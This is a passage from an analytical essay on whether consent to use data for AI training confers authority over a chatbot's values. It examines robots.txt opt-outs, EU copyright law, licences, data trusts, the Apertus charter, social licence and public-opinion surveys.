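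Advocates do not see this as a reason to give up. Sapignoli and Hudson argue that Indigenous-led projects work within existing technology and redirect it, and they do not require a project to be fully independent of it. The training experiments partly support them, since a fairly small number of well-chosen examples can change a model's priorities. Elders could write those examples in Māori and test the results, as Te Hiku's specialists test transcripts. They would then have made some of the decisions about the model's values themselves, including the decision to reject those inherited from the base model.

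## Opt-outs, licences and data trusts in practice

Te Hiku's staff could explain their project to the people whose voices they wanted. A company that copies text from millions of websites does not ask each writer, so it needs another basis for claiming consent, the argument's first premise. Developers, lawmakers and campaigners have built or proposed several mechanisms, which differ in who can refuse and what they can refuse.

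| Mechanism | Who can refuse | What they can refuse | When | Does any term reach the model's values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website opt-out: a file asking AI crawlers to stay away | Whoever runs the site | Collection of its pages | Before each visit | No |
| EU reservation: a notice against automated analysis | The copyright holder | Copying, except for scientific research | Before the copying | No |
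| Behavioural-use licence: terms that forbid certain uses | The owner of the data or model | The listed uses | When someone accepts the terms | Rarely, but it could |
| Permission checked at use | An artist or other rights holder | Requests that name them or their work | At every request | Only how the model imitates them |
| Data trust: trustees who manage a group's data rights | The trustees | Access to the pooled data | Before access and at each renewal | Only if the trustees bargain for it |
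| Social licence: a community's general acceptance | Nobody in particular | The whole activity, through protest | At any time | Only if the community discusses them |

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages and copy them. Since 1994, people who run websites have been able to leave instructions for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The file names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not read. A crawler can ignore the file. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard, under which the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

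The person who controls the file is often not the author. If the radio station's website carries the aunt's interviews, the station's web manager decides whether crawlers may read them, and a cousin who has copied one onto a family-history site decides for that copy. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that nobody can find and opt out every copy of a work, or do so for every AI system.

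*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of these files, is now mostly of historical interest. It was carried out for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces where training text comes from, and audited 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of such text. In mid-2023, websites had closed about 1% of the text to at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 they had closed 5–7%. For the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

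The audit also found many refusals that a crawler would miss. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of the text in one collection, roughly nine times as much as robots.txt did. On 4.5% of sites, robots.txt blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but not ClaudeBot, its documented crawler. A developer that follows only robots.txt will therefore collect much text whose owners have tried to refuse.

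News sites have since become much more restrictive. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that only 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, while 467 (82.1%) did not mention any AI crawler. These figures are a poor guide to what poets or village archivists want, because startups want people to find them and the researchers sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers.

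The evidence on whether crawlers obey is mixed. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a study in which crawlers that claimed to respect the file generally did. Hutiri and colleagues cite another in which compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, and some bots posed as others with more access. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare documented the AI search firm Perplexity using undeclared crawlers to read sites that had blocked its declared one.

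### What European law adds

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has "expressly reserved" that right "in an appropriate manner", as quoted by the lawyer Ian Gauci. For online material, the directive gives the example of a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A separate article of the directive lets universities and museums mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of this use.

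Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models at all, and the question has reached the EU's highest court (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The case, *Like Company v Google Ireland*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot. According to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026), the judges must decide whether training a language model on protected works counts as reproducing them and, if so, whether the exception permits it. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the court to be cautious in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He found that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses their articles in real time. The judges had not yet ruled.

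Even if the court decides that the exception covers training, relying on it does not give a developer anyone's consent. A legislature has permitted the copying of works whose owners stay silent, much as a law might let hikers cross any field without a "keep out" sign, even if the farmer never agreed. The developer's right to train would come from elected lawmakers who were deciding about copying, not about what a chatbot should tell a brother and sister.

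Copyright is also the wrong tool for controlling values because it protects how someone expresses an opinion, not the opinion itself. The aunt might be able to reserve the text of her interviews, but not the view that families should settle their quarrels at home.

### Whether silence is consent

People sometimes consent by saying nothing. John Simmons, the contemporary defender of Locke, imagined a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody objects, so all of them have agreed. Simmons thought their silence counted as consent because the members knew the chairman was asking for their agreement, had a clear moment in which to object, could easily do so, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

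A software company that launched its website in 2026 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Its staff probably know about AI crawlers. Several large AI companies now use separate crawlers for search and training, so a site can allow the search crawler and block the training one, as 15 of the startups in the study by Mehri and colleagues did. If the others didn't change the file, many of them may not have minded their sites being used for training.

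The aunt's interviews fail nearly every condition. The radio station put them online years before OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so its silence then could not have been a decision about AI training. Like Hume's sleeping passenger, the aunt has had no chance to choose. If the station wanted to refuse now, its web manager would have to keep up with a growing list of AI crawlers and similar agents, of which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted 63. Barring all crawlers would be simpler, but it would also keep out search engines. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find, which would seriously hurt a station that wants listeners.

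Longpre and colleagues decline to say that a site without restrictions has consented. That is the right default for old material. Where silence does amount to consent, it covers only collection and training, because nobody has asked the site's owner about anything else. Newer signals let owners distinguish between training, search and the use of a page in an answer. Hutiri and colleagues list one, TDMRep, that accepts custom terms. The station could use it to forbid chatbots that send siblings to court, but probably no crawler would act on this.

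### How refusals change what is left

If a developer honours every refusal, the mix of the remaining text depends on who refused. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents about family quarrels, 600 favour settling them within the family (view A) and 400 favour going to court (view B). If half of A's authors opt out but only a tenth of B's do, 300 documents remain for A and 360 for B. A's share falls from 60% to about 45%, so view A goes from the majority to the minority because more of its holders refused.

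More generally, if a fraction a of A's authors and a fraction b of B's authors refuse, the refusals multiply the ratio of A to B by

(1 − a) / (1 − b).

In this example, the factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.83. The side that refuses more often ends up with a smaller share of the text, whatever its initial size. To the extent that pretraining text influences a model's values, refusal moves those values away from the values of the people who refused.

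In the data that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected, 1,908 of the 3,179 reputable news sites with a valid robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 45 of 493 misinformation sites. If a developer avoided every site that barred any AI crawler completely, the reputable share of the remaining sites would fall from 87% to 74%. The effect on any one developer would be smaller, because most of these sites bar only some crawlers.

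It also seems to be smaller in the text that developers actually use. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that barred the AI crawlers on their list as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the text. The remainder had proportionally less news and science and more personal blogs, but was otherwise much the same. The researchers trained one small model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, which averaged 42.5% and 42.8%, respectively, on ten tests of general knowledge. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, a third model scored 42.6%.

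These tests measured knowledge, so they cannot show whether the models would give different advice. They suggest that a developer can honour refusals while losing very little of what its models know. One reason is that other sites republish the same material. The share of documents with a 50-word passage matching text from the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after the newspaper's own site was removed.

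The developer could restore the original balance of views by counting each remaining document for A twice and each one for B about 1.11 times. But it would need to know what the refusers thought, and it would be reconstructing their views after they had asked to be left out. Some refusers might welcome this because they wanted to protect their own words but still have their view represented. Others might object to helping the chatbot in any way, and a robots.txt file doesn't show which kind of refuser wrote it.

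So an older villager who distrusts the developer has two unattractive options. She can allow the training and help build a chatbot whose values someone else will choose, or she can refuse, in which case the chatbot may learn slightly more from people who disagree with her.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A licence lets an owner attach conditions to consent. Behavioural-use licences, for example, let others copy and adapt a model or dataset but forbid particular uses. BigScience, the international collaboration in which Jernite and colleagues worked, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. Users may not use the model to exploit minors or provide medical advice, among other restrictions, and anyone who distributes a modified version must apply the same restrictions to it.

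Licence terms such as BLOOM's restrict what people do with a model but do not change how it tends to respond. A clinic that presented BLOOM as a doctor would break the licence, but the licence would not change what BLOOM says about a rash. A landlord might obey a ban on using a chatbot to screen tenants, even if the chatbot gives answers that favour landlords whenever someone asks about rent.

A dataset's owner could write a more ambitious clause than the one in Te Hiku's licence, which covers derived models. The council, for example, could require any chatbot trained on its recordings to suggest a mediator before a lawyer. To enforce this, it would have to test the chatbot, notice a breach and afford a lawsuit. It would also have no contract with a developer that had found the same recordings elsewhere.

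Many contributors never get to negotiate. *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) describes Thuy, an invented Vietnamese activist. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of cultural objects so that its image generator will depict them accurately. The company can then put the improved generator behind a paywall, so that her community has to pay for something it helped to make. Textbook publishers may stop consulting Vietnamese people because the generator's pictures now look right. Thuy agreed to take part and wanted better pictures, so her consent may be valid, but it gave her no control over the data, the model or what people do with it.

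### Permission checked at the time of use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI object that permission to train is a single decision about every future use of a model. They propose a second check each time someone asks the model to generate something. One program identifies what the user wants and which people or works the request names. Another looks up those names in a consent registry, where rights holders have recorded their conditions, and checks whether the request meets them. The system treats anyone missing from the registry as having refused.

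In one example, a user asks for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system refuses because Grimes has agreed that people may combine her voice with their own original material, but not with someone else's song. It would have refused anyway, because nobody has registered the song. It then suggests a request that Grimes's terms allow, such as using her voice with a song the user has written.

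For the uses it covers, this is a much better form of consent than robots.txt, because silence counts as refusal. Rights holders can set an end date or change their minds, and the change applies from the next request without requiring unlearning, which is difficult. This solves much of the problem that Pistilli and Trevelin raise about consenting once to a system that keeps changing.

But the check works only when a request refers to a specific person. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that no one can consent on behalf of a whole genre or artistic era. They also leave open who should run the registry and what happens when several rights holders disagree. If the woman asks what to do about her father's land, her question names no contributor, so the system has nothing to look up, even if her aunt's interviews helped shape the answer. If she asks what her aunt would have said, the registry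 could stop the chatbot from impersonating the aunt, or allow it only for relatives. The aunt might care a great deal about this control over her voice and reputation, but it would not change the chatbot's ordinary advice.

### Apertus and its charter

Apertus, a Swiss language model, is a useful case because its makers took both data opt-outs and the model's values seriously and dealt with them separately. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail.

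Developers who respect robots.txt usually check it only when they collect a page. The Apertus team took the January 2025 versions of the files, for up to two million of the largest sources, and applied them to text that others had collected as far back as 2013. If a site had opted out since its pages were collected, the team removed those pages too. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The rule is unusually generous to site owners, but when the team could not obtain a file, it treated the text as usable, so it would have treated an archive whose website had shut down as consenting.

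The model's values came from two other sources. For uncontroversial topics, the team used an existing reward model that other developers had trained on 26 million pairs of answers. For controversial topics, it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. It then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97% of those who took a side said yes. Agreement was lowest, though still above 90%, for the article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice.

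Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored possible answers from 1 to 9 on how well they fitted the charter, and the team trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring ones. One article supports fair group decisions and another supports respect for individual choice, which could conflict in the case of the woman and her brother. A third article calls for handling such trade-offs openly but gives neither side priority. In training, Qwen's scores would therefore have influenced the advice more than anything the 163 residents said.

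The owners of the websites had no role in this, and the team did not choose the residents on the basis of whether their writing was in the training data. The team could have honoured the same refusals and written a charter with the opposite priorities, or kept the charter and ignored the refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the project plans to open the charter to wider participation. That would give more people a say in the values, but it would not extend the original permissions to cover them.

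Users have since begun to influence the model too. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced that Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, incorporated feedback on the first version. In September, Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that the researchers would also receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. These users can't stop a release either, but their opinions are better evidence about the model's values than a website owner's silence, because they are commenting on answers they have seen.

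### Data trusts

Website owners can at least edit a file to signal refusal, but most individuals have no comparable means, and a company has little reason to negotiate with any one of them. In "Bottom-up Data Trusts" (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their data rights under trustees. In a trust, an old device of English law, a trustee manages property for others and owes them undivided loyalty, which courts enforce. Data trustees would exercise their members' legal rights, such as the right to have data erased, and negotiate the terms on which anyone could use the pool.

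Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different policies. One might support medical research, while another might put privacy or income first. People would join the one that suited them and could move to another if they were dissatisfied. This is a promising way to meet the first premise. Members would know that they had joined, someone competent would read the contracts, and the trustees could deal with the forty updates a year that would overwhelm a village council. Lawyers disagree, though, about whether a trust can hold rights over personal data.

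Like the council, though, trustees could decide what a chatbot says about inheritance only if members had explicitly given them that task.

Jernite and colleagues designed a related structure for BigScience. A Data Stewardship Organization would bring together rights holders, researchers and others with a stake in a multilingual collection to decide how to build and manage it. Local values would take precedence in local decisions, and participants could revise the organisation's principles as their needs changed. The design covers creating, selecting, hosting, tracking and deleting data, but not post-training. A community could demand the removal of its letters from the collection and still have no say when a developer's raters compared two answers about land.

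The projects built since then are fairly modest. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence helped to lead, funded three British pilots in 2022, covering data on births and children's health in Scotland, patient records held by family doctors, and information about the town of Brixham in Devon. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded choirs around Britain to train AI models, and worked with the Serpentine gallery in London on a trust to govern the recordings. The EU's Data Governance Act has created rules for neutral data intermediaries, including cooperatives, that help people exercise their rights. None of these efforts was intended to negotiate the values of a general chatbot.

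### Bargaining over post-training

Trustees could nevertheless make some control over post-training a condition of access. Suppose the valley puts its recordings into a trust and its members authorise the trustees to negotiate about the chatbot's advice as well. The trustees might offer the developer a contract with these terms:

1. The developer receives a third of the recordings on signing and the rest in stages.
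2. Members write several hundred sample answers about land, marriage and other family matters, and the developer uses them in the final stage of fine-tuning.
3. Before each major release, a panel puts 100 unpublished questions to the version that users will get. If the panel accepts fewer than 90 answers, the developer may not release that version in the valley's language.
4. The developer announces later changes in advance and pays for new tests.
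5. If it breaks these terms, it receives no more recordings and has to withdraw the service.

Testing the final version is important because later training can undo earlier work. The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues shows why the panel should ask about actual disputes rather than principles. The developer should not see the questions beforehand.

Whether the developer is willing to sign depends on what it could earn without the trust. Suppose a chatbot trained on the recordings would earn €500,000 a year, and one trained only on text from the web would earn €420,000. The recordings are then worth €80,000 a year to the developer. If the tests and extra training cost €50,000, it should sign, and the trustees could also charge up to €30,000 in fees. If better web data raised the web-only chatbot's earnings to €470,000, the recordings would be worth only €30,000, less than the cost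 of the tests and training, and the developer would do better not to sign.

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that owners of general text have very little leverage of this kind. Even removing all the news publishers on a long list barely affected the researchers' models. Owners of scarce material have more leverage. In the same study, excluding major biomedical publishers weakened performance in that field. Recordings of a rare dialect may also be hard to replace, although OpenAI found plenty of spoken Māori on the web without Te Hiku's help.

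However, a developer cannot get people's future cooperation by scraping. It may need new recordings, fluent reviewers, good test questions and a recommendation on the local radio station. Trustees who hand over the whole archive at the start give up much of their bargaining power, because it is very hard to remove material from a trained model.

In "Data Leverage" (2021), Nicholas Vincent and colleagues distinguish three ways the public can pressure technology companies. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data to make the system worse (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution). A strike by the valley might only increase the share of the chatbot's training text that comes from elsewhere, and poisoning would harm the woman who relies on the chatbot's advice. Contribution looks more useful, if another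 developer wants the recordings and will accept the terms on post-training.

Even successful bargaining would not show that the trustees ought to decide. People in the next valley use the same chatbot but have no recordings to sell, so a system based on leverage would give them nothing. The trustees' duty of loyalty could make this worse, because it requires them to put their own members first when interests conflict. The trust's founders could avoid this by making every user and co-heir a beneficiary. But then the trustees would represent those people because the chatbot affects them, and it would no longer matter who had supplied the data.

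### Social licence

In *Beyond checking a box*, Verhulst and Addo propose a "social licence" as an alternative to individual consent. The idea comes from mining and similar industries in the 1990s, where a company could hold every official permit and still face local opposition. Verhulst and Addo use the term to mean a community's acceptance of an activity, such as the reuse of data, because the activity seems to fit the community's values and interests. They argue that tick-box consent overlooks the needs of groups and can prevent valuable uses, such as analysing health records to avert a public health crisis. Communities would hold "data assemblies" or similar meetings to work out what they find acceptable, and these should include people whom such processes usually leave out.

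An assembly suits AI better than individual consent in one respect, because it could hear the brother even though he contributed nothing. It could also meet again when the technology changed.

Nobody grants a social licence, so it has no signature or date, and it may be unclear what it covers and who can revoke it. A developer could cite the absence of protests as proof that it has one, which would again treat silence as consent. Verhulst and Addo define the licence by how well an activity seems to fit a community's values, so it is closer to perceived legitimacy than to a right to decide, and a charming chatbot might earn one quickly.

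A developer still has obligations to individuals when most people accept its use of data. If nine in ten villagers are happy for a developer to use their old letters, the tenth can still object to the use of hers. Verhulst and Addo worry that putting individual choices first could disrupt the social fabric in more collective societies. But a young woman who disagrees with her elders about inheritance has probably had that argument used against her, and she may need a right of refusal most in such a society.

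The assemblies are the best part of the proposal. Suppose the valley's assembly had a defined membership, and people had authorised it to vote on the chatbot's advice as well as on the recordings, and to block a release. The developer could then point to the assembly's agreement as a decision, which the assembly could later withdraw.

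## Surveys of what people agree to and whom they trust to decide

Assemblies with that much power over a chatbot are rare, so most of the evidence about what people would accept comes from surveys. Some are about whether developers may use people's data, and others are about whom people trust to run or regulate AI. A person's answers to the two may differ. The aunt, for example, might gladly let the developer train on her interviews but object to its deciding what the chatbot tells her niece.

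### What makes people willing to share their data

Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, tested how the terms of a request affect whether people agree to it. They showed 157 US adults 12 short invitations each to studies in which participants would talk to a language model, and people said yes or no to each one. The researchers varied seven conditions, which made 864 possible invitations. People said yes to 61% of the invitations.

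| Condition | Versions | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Name attached, partly anonymous, fully anonymous | About 40%, 60% and over 80% said yes |
| Topic | Medical advice, film recommendations | Higher for films |
| Consent to later uses | None sought, notice only, opt-out, opt-in | Lowest when none was sought; no clear difference among the rest |
| Storage | Two months, four years, indefinitely | Lower for indefinite storage than for two months |
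| Training | None, to improve accuracy, to personalise answers | Higher for personalisation than for none |
| Who runs the model | A US science agency, OpenAI | No overall effect |
| Who may reuse the data | The same researchers only, or others and companies too | No overall effect |

The last two conditions did matter in some combinations. For example, people were less willing to let outsiders reuse data that could identify them.

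The researchers had not expected training to make people more willing. They think participants saw a personal benefit, since most already used ChatGPT. They also acknowledge that the invitations described the benefits of training but not its risks, such as a model repeating private details. Nearly half the participants said they were unfamiliar with how AI companies handle data. Alzughbi and colleagues therefore warn ethics boards not to treat participants' indifference as permission to weaken protections.

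None of the seven conditions concerned what the model would say or who would choose its values. The invitations described training as a way to "improve the general accuracy" of the model's answers, which suggests that the questions have right answers. People might have responded differently if told that their conversations would teach the model how to advise families about inheritance.

### Writers, artists and the wider public

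Support is much lower when data is used without consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour. Of 76 people who research or develop AI, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents lived in Europe, so the percentages are not estimates of national opinion.

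This result is compatible with the scenario study, because someone can be happy to help train a model and still resent not being asked. Participants in the scenario study were considering an invitation they could refuse, whereas Loakman and Lin asked about companies that take material without permission.

Professional writers have given similar answers. *FicSim* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% of authors opposed training on their work without their explicit consent. The *FicSim* researchers followed this principle, contacting each fan fiction author before adding a story to their dataset.

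Artists agree less about payment and ownership than about disclosure. In a survey of 252 artists reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 81% thought model makers should have to disclose in detail which images they train on. But 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit, 20% would donate it freely, and about 25% wanted some share of revenue. When asked whether AI artwork in their style should belong to them, 44% said yes and 36% said no. An artists' association that negotiated one licence for everybody would have to overrule many of its members on payment or ownership.

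Research with contributors tends to focus on permission and reward. For example, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation. A novelist who wants all three may not want to decide how a model advises strangers, or she may care more about that than about being paid.

### Responses to the UK consultation

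In December 2024 the British government asked for views on copyright and AI training. It preferred an opt-out exception much like the EU's. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered through its online service:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
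| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow copying unless the rights holder opts out | 3% |
| Allow copying with no opt-out | 0.5% |

The respondents were self-selected. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), prominent rights holders ran a well-coordinated campaign against any change that would let developers use their work without permission. Just under a third of all responses followed templates that campaigners and other organisations had circulated. The templates alone do not explain the result, because about 80% of the remaining online responses would have supported licensing even if every template response had been submitted online and supported it.

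A bigger problem is that respondents chose to take part. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, while most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions. People who only use chatbots had little reason to answer questions about copyright law. The 88% reflects how strongly creators felt, but it doesn't measure what share of the British public agrees with them.

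In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception, citing the strong views in the responses, gaps in the evidence and developments abroad. But all four options concerned copying, so a respondent who ticked "require a licence" expressed no view on what a licensed model should tell people.

### Whom people trust to control AI

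Pollsters ask whom people trust with AI more often than they ask who should choose a model's values. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the experiment with 1,002 Americans, held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% trust AI chatbots, but about 34% trust AI companies.

Part of this gap may come from the wording. According to *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the project asked how far people trusted chatbots "to act in their best interests" and companies "to do what is right". Someone could think that a company treats its workers badly but that its chatbot serves her well. Even so, the result should worry a developer that expects people to accept its authority because they like its product.

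The participants were also unrepresentative. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the project's account of its eighth round, reports that 67% of them were under 35 and that they tended to be urban and comfortable online. In the United States, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, 48% of people aged 65 or over and 48% of rural residents do not trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among millennials and city dwellers. The global figures therefore probably overstate how much people trust chatbots. Morning Consult also found that more Americans distrusted than trusted every group in the poll on AI, including AI companies, except themselves, their families and their friends.

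Larger surveys with more representative samples have compared governments with companies. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. The researchers estimated each feature's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals that had it.

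Safety changed how often people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, but putting governments rather than firms in charge changed it by only about 3. People chose proposals that put governments in charge about 51 or 52% of the time, and those that put firms in charge about 48 or 49%. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulation, but they disagreed on who should do it. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

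Trust in governments to regulate AI varies a great deal too. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Its chapter *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that trust in one's own country was highest in India and lowest in Greece.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, came closer to asking who should decide. In March and April 2025 they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a listed arrangement, more than half chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having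 no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally, especially since the list did not include a citizens' assembly or the people who use the systems.

In the eighth round of its survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about an imaginary global fund for sharing the wealth from AI. Once the fund had reached global scale, 69% wanted a large representative council to run it. But 48% wanted the council's members chosen mainly for their expertise, compared with 34% who wanted elections. People might want something similar for a model's values, though deciding who receives money is different from deciding what a chatbot says about family quarrels.

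### Asking the same people both questions

No published survey seems to have asked the same people whether a developer may use their data and who should decide how the resulting model behaves. Two studies come fairly close. Alzughbi and colleagues varied both who ran the model and what happened to the data, but running a model is not the same as choosing its values. The eighth Global Dialogue asked the same people why everyone should share in AI's benefits and who should manage the money. Only 13% said the reason was that developers had trained AI on personal data without consent, while 46% said it was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. These questions were about wealth, however, and people who think humanity as a whole created AI may not want humanity as a whole to govern it.

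Separate surveys cannot show how many of the people who agree to data use also accept the developer's authority over values, even if both surveys have perfect samples. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of the valley would let the developer train on their recordings, and another finds that 40% would let it decide the chatbot's advice. The share who would accept both could range from 10% to 40%. So among those who agree to the training, between one in seven and four in seven would also let the developer decide the advice. If the share were one in seven, permission to use data would be a very poor guide to whether people accept the developer's choice of values.

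A survey of the valley could ask each person whether the developer may train on her recordings, whether it may decide what the chatbot says about inherited land, and whether she thinks a yes to the first question includes a yes to the second. The last answer would show how people understand their own consent, which matters to its scope on both Manson's and Dougherty's accounts. The researchers could also tell a random half of the respondents that the developer had obtained consent for all its data. If that half were more willing than the others to accept the developer's decisions about advice, being told about the consent would have increased the model's perceived legitimacy, whether or not it ought to.

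### Perceived legitimacy as an aim of regulation

Surveys of trust and acceptance measure perceived legitimacy, or something close to it. Even that measure is imperfect, because people can trust someone's competence without thinking she has a right to decide. For example, people in the Global Dialogues trusted family doctors more than chatbots. Yet few patients would let a doctor decide how to divide their father's land.

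Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that lawmakers should explicitly aim for AI to be perceived as legitimate, as well as safe and useful. His main example is social media. The platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a public revolt over a few companies' authority to set the rules. In his view, people comply and cooperate more readily with an authority they consider rightful, and good results alone do not persuade them that it is.

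He proposes that institutions people already recognise should make the important rules, that the reasons for those rules should come in a form familiar to the people concerned, and that anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. In the valley, the council might adopt the rule about inherited land at a public meeting and explain it in the local language, and the brother might be able to challenge the chatbot's advice before a panel with the power to change it. These proposals make sense even to someone who cares only about normative legitimacy, because the brother deserves a hearing whether or not it makes him trust the chatbot.

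The main objection is that people can accept a body that has no right to decide. In the Global Dialogues, 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. If acceptance were enough, a chatbot might have a better claim to govern than an unpopular parliament, and a regulator that aimed only at acceptance could succeed by improving a company's publicity. Abiri does not claim that acceptance is enough. He says law cannot manufacture trust, and that appeals boards like the one Meta set up can justify how a platform applies its rules but not why it should have such power.

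Acceptance is especially weak evidence of legitimacy when the body being judged has produced it. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. A chatbot may influence its users, though it does not coerce them as a government can. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% felt less certain. Because of the autonomy trap, a favourable poll of people who grew up with the chatbot would provide little evidence of legitimacy.

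Still, people who live under an authority learn things about it that outsiders may miss, such as whether it listens to complaints, keeps its promises and stays out of matters that are not its business. Their continued acceptance is some evidence that it has a right to decide when they know who is deciding, have seen it make mistakes and could object without much trouble.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often a body without the right to decide would win the same acceptance. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the council has the right to decide the chatbot's advice. If 80% of rightful bodies and 40% of others would keep people's informed acceptance for ten years, such acceptance should raise the observer's confidence that the council has this right to about 67%. If 60% of rightful bodies and 50% of others would do well in a single poll,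 a good result should raise it only to about 55%. A single poll will usually be the weaker evidence, because it is easier to win by luck or advertising.

Most existing surveys are of the weaker kind. Each Global Dialogue surveys opinion of AI companies in general, so steady results across rounds show that public opinion is stable, not that people have watched a particular company make decisions and continued to accept its authority. Similarly, participants in OpenAI's study agreed with many of the rankings based on OpenAI's rules but did not say whether OpenAI should be the one to write those rules.
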